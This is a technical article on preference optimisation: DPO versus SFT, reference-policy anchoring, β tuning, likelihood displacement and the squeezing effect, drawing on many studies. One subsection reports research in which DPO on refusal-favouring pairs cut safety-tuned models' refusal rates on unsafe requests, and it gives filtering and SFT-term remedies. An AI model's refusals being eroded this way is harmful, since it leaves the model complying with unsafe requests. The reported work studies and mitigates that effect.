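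A good demonstration also constrains the model more than a comparison does. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a third answer that isn't in any preference pair. A policy that gives them probabilities of 20%, 0% and 80% has zero DPO loss, whereas the SFT loss reaches zero only when the preferred answer has a probability of 100%. SFT therefore specifies the target more exactly when a task has one right answer and the demonstration contains it.

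Filtering can't help when every available answer has some fault, and it provides no training signal about mistakes that appear in the model's own writing but in none of the demonstrations. A fair test of whether these limits matter in practice has to give both methods the same good answers, as the CPO comparison did by training its SFT baseline on the best of three translations.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter model. They sampled eight summaries of each post and ranked them with a larger model trained on human preferences. According to the ranking model, the original SFT model's summaries beat the human-written references 45% of the time. Further SFT on the best of each eight raised that to 65%. Training on ranked pairs from the same kind of samples, with an SFT term on the best one, raised it to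 86%.

The ranking model was again used for both selection and evaluation, but here people also evaluated the filtered alternative. On 100 posts, raters picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time and the filtered-SFT summary 5% of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at 37.5 words against 28.3, but Zhao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among summaries of similar length. These results count strongly against the filtering reply, though they come from one task and a small model from 2023.

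Agrawal and colleagues got a less lopsided result when they trained TowerInstruct-7B, another translation model, on 18,000 new pairs. On translations from English, its COMET score was 84.3 before training, 84.3 after SFT on the chosen translations and 85.1 after CPO. The model gave a higher probability to the translation that the linguists preferred 53.3% of the time before training, 58.5% after SFT and 59.5% after CPO. SFT therefore achieved most of CPO's improvement in ranking translations, which counts against the claim that SFT can't teach a model what to avoid, though it is unclear why this improvement did little for the COMET score.

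### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Pan and colleagues compared further SFT on the best answers with two forms of DPO that used those answers as the chosen ones. In one form, the policy generated the rejected answers during training, and in the other, they were the fixed worst-grade answers. The table covers AlpacaEval 2 and tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction-following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school maths (GSM8K).

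| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejected answers from the policy | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Pan and colleagues explain why SFT and the first form of DPO perform almost equally well. When the policy samples its own rejected answers and β is small, the updates that lower the probability of those answers nearly cancel out on average, because lowering every answer's probability by the same proportion changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The remaining update is roughly SFT on the chosen answers, with a mild pull towards the reference policy.

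DPO with fixed bad answers is a better test of the case for a preference term. It scores barely higher than SFT on AlpacaEval 2, where imitating better answers accounts for nearly all of the gain, but three to five points higher on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. On a smaller set of prompts, its lead on those three tests shrinks to between 0.8 and 2.4 points, and SFT is slightly ahead in maths. The rejected answers seem to help, but much less than the SLiC-HF results suggest.

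DPO can also perform worse than SFT. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports one such case on a shared set of prompts, but does not generalise from it. The way the experiment built its preference pairs may explain the result. The rejected answer was normally one that broke the instructions, but when no candidate did, the longest was rejected instead. Some pairs therefore trained the model to be brief regardless of the instructions.

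In the most recent test, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares applying DPO directly to first-stage models with running SFT on each model's own filtered solutions before DPO. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 31.0 to 37.1 with DPO alone and to 42.8 with SFT first, so DPO alone achieved about half of the total gain. The number of preference pairs does not explain the gap, since the direct route had only 7% fewer. Qwen3.8-27B started at 79.0 and ended at 78.8 with DPO alone and 79.6 with SFT first.

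## The case for the reference policy as the only anchor

In the chemistry experiments, running SFT before DPO improved the results. Defenders of plain DPO accept this but see no further use for demonstrations after SFT. In their approach, a developer starts from the SFT checkpoint, uses it as the reference policy and trains on the preference term alone. The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO already penalises divergence from that checkpoint, so an SFT term would be a redundant second anchor.

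In principle, the closed-form optimum limits how far the policy can move from the SFT model. If no two answers to a prompt differ in reward by more than $R$, the odds of one answer against another can change by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$. On this argument, β alone determines how much of the SFT model's behaviour is preserved. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a garbled answer that is a billion times less likely than a good one under the SFT model stays at least 45,000 times less likely, even if the reward wrongly favours it.

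### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO against SFT on the chosen answers and against proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

One experiment in the DPO paper bears directly on anchoring because it measured KL divergence from the reference policy. GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. DPO's loss has no explicit KL term, yet it produced policies that stayed close to the reference, at least on this small, well-controlled problem.

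GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. SFT on the chosen summaries unsurprisingly didn't improve the starting model significantly, since those summaries came from a similar SFT model and the model had little new to learn from them. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won against the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

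For dialogue, the team applied DPO to Pythia-2.8B after SFT on the chosen answers. The resulting model matched a far more compute-intensive method, which draws 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

These 2023 experiments gave good evidence for choosing DPO over PPO. They did not test DPO with an SFT term, so they can't show that the term is unnecessary.

### How tight the anchor should be

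If β is the only control on the anchor, its value matters a lot. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

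| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | broken output |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than the customary 0.1, and close to values at which performance collapses. Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

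A looser anchor helped the policies rank answers. The Mistral model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of validation pairs before DPO, 49.5% after DPO at β = 0.1 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. But the model trained at β = 0.005 wrote worse answers than the one trained at β = 0.01, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the instability to individual tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the answer, lost the most probability. It lost more at smaller β, and answers grew longer. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were 75% longer than before DPO.

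Even the ideal KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose the reference policy would stop at a certain point with probability 0.5, and the new policy never stops there but keeps the other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence at that point is only log 2, or 0.69, because it is averaged over the tokens the new policy samples, which no longer include the stop token. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.007 units of reward, which a small bonus for length would outweigh.

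The same experiments are good evidence for keeping a reference policy. When Liu and colleagues removed it and used β times the policy's own log-probability as the reward, the best score was 12.84 and the answers were more than three times as long as the SFT model's. DPO at its best β also beat ORPO, which has an SFT term but no reference policy. ORPO scored 14.7 after comparable training. DPO would have lost that comparison at β = 0.1, so some reported advantages of methods with an SFT term may come from a badly tuned DPO baseline.

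The reference policy doesn't have to be the SFT checkpoint. With the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With the even stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it was only 15.37. For Tulu 2, the Llama reference raised the best score to 11.17, while the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong reference helps only when it resembles the model in training, for instance through a shared base model. This explanation fits all four results, but they proposed it after seeing them. The Mistral model's gain also complicates the case for the SFT checkpoint as anchor, because its best reference was a different model trained on different data.

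### Twenty variants of the loss

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested whether changes to the DPO loss improve on the original. The experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on preference pairs built from its own solutions to GSM8K problems, using five random seeds for each of 20 losses. Plain DPO averaged 49.76%. ORPO came first with 53.89%, followed by DPOP with 53.62%. DPOP is a DPO variant designed to stop the probability of the chosen answer from falling below its reference probability.

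Neither ORPO's lead over DPO (p = 0.013) nor DPOP's (p = 0.019) was statistically significant. With 19 comparisons against DPO, some would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so Li divided it by 19 to get 0.0026. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. SimPO drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over each answer's length. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

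That claim is stronger than the data allow. A result that misses a strict threshold may still reflect a real difference, and five noisy runs per method can detect only large ones. Plain DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points and ORPO's 0.60. With that much scatter, ORPO would have needed a lead of more than six points to pass the threshold. Its lead of 4.12 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, which can't be right when the standard deviation of DPO's scores is more than twice that.

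The scatter is hard to interpret. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with identical training loss, because a software fault kept the seed from changing the order of the data. Each variant also ran at its published default settings, including β = 0.1 for DPO, and the previous study gives reason to doubt that value.

At other sizes, Li compared fewer methods and left out ORPO and DPOP. The table shows GSM8K accuracy. The 1.5B row comes from reruns with the fault corrected, so its DPO score differs slightly from the one above.

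| Model size | Start | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

Here SFT means imitating the dataset's correct solutions. It beat DPO by five points at 1.5B parameters, the model size used in the 20-way comparison, so ORPO may have led that comparison simply because it includes imitation. At 7B, DPO beat SFT, and imitation added almost nothing.

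Much of the variation comes from formatting. The 3B starting model scores 62.9% when the grader accepts an answer in any format, compared with 10.7% under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule at 7B, DPO leads at 85.0%, ahead of SimPO at 81.0% and SFT at 80.3%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods at 1.5B scored within 0.54 points of one another. The study therefore gives no stable ranking of plain DPO against losses with an SFT term, and it provides no evidence on that comparison above 1.5B.

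### What the KL guarantee leaves open

The main objection to relying on the reference policy is mathematical. The KL-regularised optimum depends on the reward of every possible answer, while a preference dataset compares only a few. The DPO loss does not depend on how much probability goes to the other answers.

Suppose there are three possible replies to the customer with the late parcel. A gives the delivery date, B leaves it out, and C stands for everything else, including nonsense. People compare only A and B, and 80% prefer A. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is four times what it was under the reference policy. Both trained policies in the table meet this condition.

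| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.15 |
| Second trained policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 1.17 |

The second policy writes nonsense 90% of the time, yet no policy can have a lower loss on these labels. This is consistent with the derivation, because the policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum for a reward function that rates C far above A, and no label rules that function out. Unlike DPO, an RLHF run would sample C, score it and incur the KL penalty.

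A second gap concerns the compared answers. Most datasets label one answer in each pair as preferred, rather than recording a split such as 80/20. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ then keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so it approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. Liu and colleagues describe a variant, IPO, as a response to this kind of overfitting. It uses a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the loss rises if the difference exceeds it.

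Defenders can reply that real training takes only a few small steps and stops well short of such extremes. The model also uses the same parameters for related answers, so if it learns to give dates in one reply, it tends to give them in others. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers in each pair from the SFT model, so that the comparisons cover what the model is likely to write. Their sentiment experiment shows that divergence can stay low under these conditions. But then much of the anchoring comes from the small steps and the choice of data. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen answers, shows that these safeguards sometimes fail.

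### When the reference favours the rejected answer

The reference policy can also keep the model from correcting a mistake. In the earlier example, DPO nearly stopped correcting a pair that the policy still ranked wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction, and it could affect a large share of training. On UltraFeedback, the reference assigned the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs, even when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through preference training.

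Some of that 45% may reflect length rather than quality. Yuan and colleagues summed log-probabilities without adjusting for length, and each extra token lowers the sum. A reference policy can therefore give a long, good answer a lower probability than a short, bad one, even if it has no tendency to write the bad one.

Their remedy, HyPO, changes one term in the margin:

$$m_{\text{HyPO}} = \beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)$$

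When the reference favours the chosen answer, HyPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Otherwise, it treats the reference as neutral. In the earlier example, HyPO changes the margin from 2 to −1 and the weight from 0.119 to 0.731, so the pair continues to have a strong effect on training.

Yuan and colleagues ran DPO and HyPO from the same Llama-3-8B SFT checkpoint with identical settings. The DPO policy preferred the chosen answer on 55.9% of validation pairs, and the HyPO policy on 60.4%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO. Using an SFT term instead, at the best weight they found, gave 26.1%. The unadjusted win rate rose more, from 21.9% with DPO to 28.5% with HyPO, which would fit a shift towards longer answers. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects a stronger reference policy and an extra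 margin that every pair must exceed.

HyPO partly supports the case for using the reference policy as the only anchor. It improves on DPO without an SFT term, but does so by ignoring the reference on a large share of pairs. Where a label is wrong and the reference was right, it will push the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO would, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. It also changes only the weight on each pair, so it places no new constraint on answers outside the dataset.

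### Open training pipelines

The Nemotron-4 team added an SFT term to DPO, but public documentation for several later pipelines describes DPO without one. Technical reports often omit the full loss, so a report that does not mention an SFT term is weaker evidence that none was used than a published formula without one.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the same stages in the same order to build models for research on detecting training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) does too, and gives the clearest reason to avoid imitating the chosen answers. Its preference pairs for reasoning contain a chosen solution from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Further SFT on the chosen solutions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5,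 while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

The Olmo team suggests that the chosen solutions were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. The model could still learn from the contrast between those solutions and weaker ones, an idea known as delta learning. An SFT term on the chosen solutions would have pulled the model towards text that was harming it, though a term with a small weight might have done much less damage than a full SFT stage. DPO also lowered the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 79.7 to 75.2.

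The contrast may not be enough on its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.17 points, while a mixed preference set raised it by 3.18.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how DPO on Olmo 3's preference data lowered Instella's accuracy below that of its SFT checkpoint. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The same recipe caused no such loss in a conventional model. The developers suspected the mechanisms for spreading tokens evenly among the sub-networks, because they had set these mechanisms for much higher learning rates. After they switched them off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. A drop in accuracy after DPO therefore doesn't always mean that the anchor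 is weak.

*Thomson* (2026) gives another reason for running DPO before reinforcement learning, which is that preference data can teach a model its identity and output format with fewer resources. That pipeline has no separate SFT stage either, since its developers mix instruction-style examples into an earlier round of continued pre-training.

Other developers have moved to online DPO, in which the current policy writes new answers during training and a judge or reward model ranks them. This weakens the objection about unseen answers, because if probability drifts towards nonsense, the policy will start to write it and the judge can mark it down. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO after SFT matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO.

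*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) adds a refinement that also addresses margins that grow without limit. Its reward model gives a probability $p$ that one answer is better, and the loss weights the two possible orderings by $p$ and $1-p$. The margin that minimises the loss is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.55 and 2.9 when $p$ is 0.95.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives the most detailed account, which lists its DPO settings and mentions no SFT term. In a test starting from the 8-billion-parameter model's SFT checkpoint, offline DPO left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 80.0 against 80.2, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so the developers ran an offline stage first. That stage uses β = 25, but the loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, so for a 250-token answer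 this is equivalent to β = 0.1 without the division. Over the whole preference stage, the share of degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the larger one.

These developers explain why they use DPO, but not why they leave out an SFT term. Their results show that a model can improve without one, but they don't report a comparison of training with and without the term. In the released Apertus models, DPO comes after reinforcement learning. If the starting checkpoint is also the reference policy, as it usually is, the anchor is a model that has already moved away from its demonstrations.

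## Why preferred answers can lose probability under DPO

Chosen answers often lose probability during DPO, even though its gradient pushes each of them up. The anchor therefore seems necessary for these answers as well as for those outside the dataset. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a run in which a small model, Pythia-410M, was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of chatbot preferences. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35.

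In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drop in probability "likelihood displacement" and defined it as occurring when training lowers the loss but the chosen answers' average log-probability ends below its starting value. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a common measure of DPO's accuracy doesn't detect this, because it counts only how often training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

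### What a single pair leaves open

The parcel example with three replies showed that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while mostly writing nonsense. In their work on overoptimisation, Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which the answers a, b and c have known true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b, so the loss is zero whenever b has no probability and a has some. The second row of the table shows the solution they use as their example, and the last two rows show other policies with the same loss.

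| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Half the probability on c | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nearly all on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has gained a little probability, but the policy is worse than the reference because b's probability went to c. Keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling is therefore not enough to make the policy good.

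The example shows which policies minimise the loss, but not which one training will reach. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A DPO step raises a's score, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. Once a's score has risen by 1 and b's has fallen by 1, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. When such a policy is trained on a single pair, the chosen answer gains probability at every step.

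A language model uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update meant for one answer also changes the probabilities of others. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on a single pair raises the chosen answer's probability as intended, but training on many pairs lowers the probability of many of the chosen answers.

### Why SFT makes a fall likely

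Two of DPO's authors, Rafailov and Finn, argue with two colleagues in *From r to Q* (2024) that developers should expect chosen answers to lose probability after SFT. Their argument starts from the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

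The average log-ratio between the policy and the reference, taken over the reference policy's answers, is a KL divergence with the sign reversed. It is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. If SFT has fitted the chosen answers perfectly, they have the same distribution as the reference policy's answers, so their average log-ratio can't rise above zero either.

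The average log-probability of the chosen replies can fall even when the policy improves. Suppose that 70% of the chosen replies about late parcels give the delivery date, and that the reference policy gives it at the same rate. After DPO, the policy gives the date 97% of the time. The log-ratio is +0.33 for replies with the date and −2.30 for those without, so the average log-ratio over the chosen replies is 0.7 × 0.33 − 0.3 × 2.30, or −0.46.

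The experiment in *From r to Q* used Pythia-2.8B and summaries of Reddit posts. After SFT on the chosen summaries, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without that SFT stage, the implicit reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

The assumption about the chosen answers' distribution often fails, however. If that distribution is $p$, the general relation is

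$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Chosen answers can therefore gain on average, by up to the first divergence on the right, whenever the reference policy differs from $p$. The two differ if SFT used other demonstrations. They also differ if developers sample both answers from the reference policy and label the better one as chosen, because the chosen answers are then better than the policy's typical ones. The argument then applies to chosen and rejected answers taken together, and the rejected ones can account for the whole fall.

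The assumption also fails for the training set, which usually has one chosen answer per prompt. If $p$ puts all its probability on that answer, the first divergence equals the answer's SFT loss. This loss can exceed 100 for a long answer, so the answer's probability has plenty of room to rise. The KL argument is therefore a good reason not to be alarmed by a modest fall, but it doesn't explain why DPO lowers the probability of the answers it trains the model to prefer.

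### Interference between similar answers

The explanation lies in how the two halves of the gradient interact. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small training step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta \beta\, \sigma(-m)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

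$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta \beta\, \sigma(-m)\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much an update that raises one answer's probability also raises the other's. When it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the part of the update that lowers the rejected answer reduces the chosen answer's probability by more than the other part raises it. This can happen only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the dot product is 1.5. The brackets are then $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ for the chosen answer and $1.5 - 9 = -7.5$ for the rejected one, so both answers lose probability while the gap between them widens.

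SFT on the chosen answers makes them more likely to lose probability under DPO, because an answer's gradient generally shrinks as the model fits it. The balance between the chosen and rejected gradients can also change during training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen answers slowly gained probability and then lost it, while the rejected answers lost probability throughout.

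Razin and colleagues tested a simplified case, with one-token answers and DPO on a single prompt. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they trained three models with SFT on the chosen tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token, before and after | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
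|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the chosen token's probability went mainly to variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of that probability went to tokens that meant the opposite. Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, so the KL argument can't fully explain it.

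Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it more likely to answer "Yes". A language model scores each token by the dot product of the token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the context. If the token vectors stay fixed, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, −1). Moving the hidden vector by half of this changes the scores by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the starting probabilities are 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", then "No" falls to 53%, "Never" falls to 1% and "Yes" rises to 46%.

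The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the difference happens to point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues proved that the tokens whose vectors align best with this difference gain the most.

For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

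$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test it, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained models separately on each group. Groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers, and in the low-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls.

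Part of the score's success may come from length. Pairs with a high CHES score often had a longer rejected answer. Nearly all the hidden vectors in these models have positive dot products with one another, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from each model. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both answers had the same label.

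DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The data rewarded only refusal, so a competing goal such as helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as in the "No" over "Never" test, and probability moved to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusal rates as training on the full dataset had.

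Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores turned the drop in refusals into a gain. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, but raised refusals by less. Filtering worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, so it discarded at least 85% of the data. Training on a different dataset, in which human raters had labelled answers from many models, caused no displacement even without filtering. Developers may therefore do better to collect pairs whose answers clearly differ in the relevant quality than to generate many pairs that barely differ and delete them.

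### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, which depends on how likely the rejected answer is. When training lowers one token's probability in a softmax, every other token's score rises in proportion to its own current probability. The score of the most likely token rises the most, which can lower the probability of all the others.

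The table applies one such step, of the same size, to two sets of probabilities. It covers only the push against the rejected token.

| Token | Rejected token unlikely | Rejected token likely |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest alternative | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.52 |
| Chosen | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| Other | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Rejected | 0.01 → 0.002 | 0.50 → 0.31 |

In the first case, the rejected token had a probability of only 1%, so most of the ten percentage points that the most likely alternative gained came from the chosen token and the other alternative. In the second case, the rejected token lost enough probability for the chosen token to gain a little.

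DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. Where the two answers first differ, both tokens follow the same context, so the upward push exactly cancels the downward push's redistribution of probability to other tokens. This leaves only a higher score for the chosen token and a lower one for the rejected token. Later tokens in the rejected answer follow text that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so only the downward push acts there. Its effects then spread to other contexts through the model's shared parameters.

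Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and tracked various answers to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked lost probability. To find out where the probability went, they took the most likely token at each position along the chosen answer and added up these tokens' log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

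That is strong evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show what the model would write, because each of those tokens follows the chosen answer's text rather than the model's own. Eight passes is also far more training than the single pass common in practice. Ren and Sutherland suggest this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

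Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, which Hong and colleagues had treated as a fault to correct. Here it helps, because pushing down an answer that is already likely takes less probability from the others. Judged by ChatGPT, the modified model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one before DPO and 69% after four passes. Judged by Claude, it won 47% and 60%. The advantage had shrunk by the sixth pass.

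Sampling pairs from the policy should help for the same reason, since the policy's own answers are relatively likely. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *3D-Properties*, using two Baichuan2 models and competition maths problems. The chosen and rejected solutions came either from the model itself or from outside sources. Outside chosen solutions came from the dataset, and outside rejected ones came from another model. GPT-4 graded the resulting solutions from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5.

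| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B results fit the squeezing account well, because both settings with outside rejected solutions left the model worse than before DPO. The 33B results do not, because using outside solutions as both chosen and rejected answers came second. The refusal experiment also limits the case for sampling from the policy, because its pairs came from the models themselves and this did not prevent similar answers from interfering with each other.

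Yan and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the rejected answer's dominance. In absolute value, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ times the derivative with respect to the chosen answer's probability. If the chosen answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.001, this ratio is 400, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

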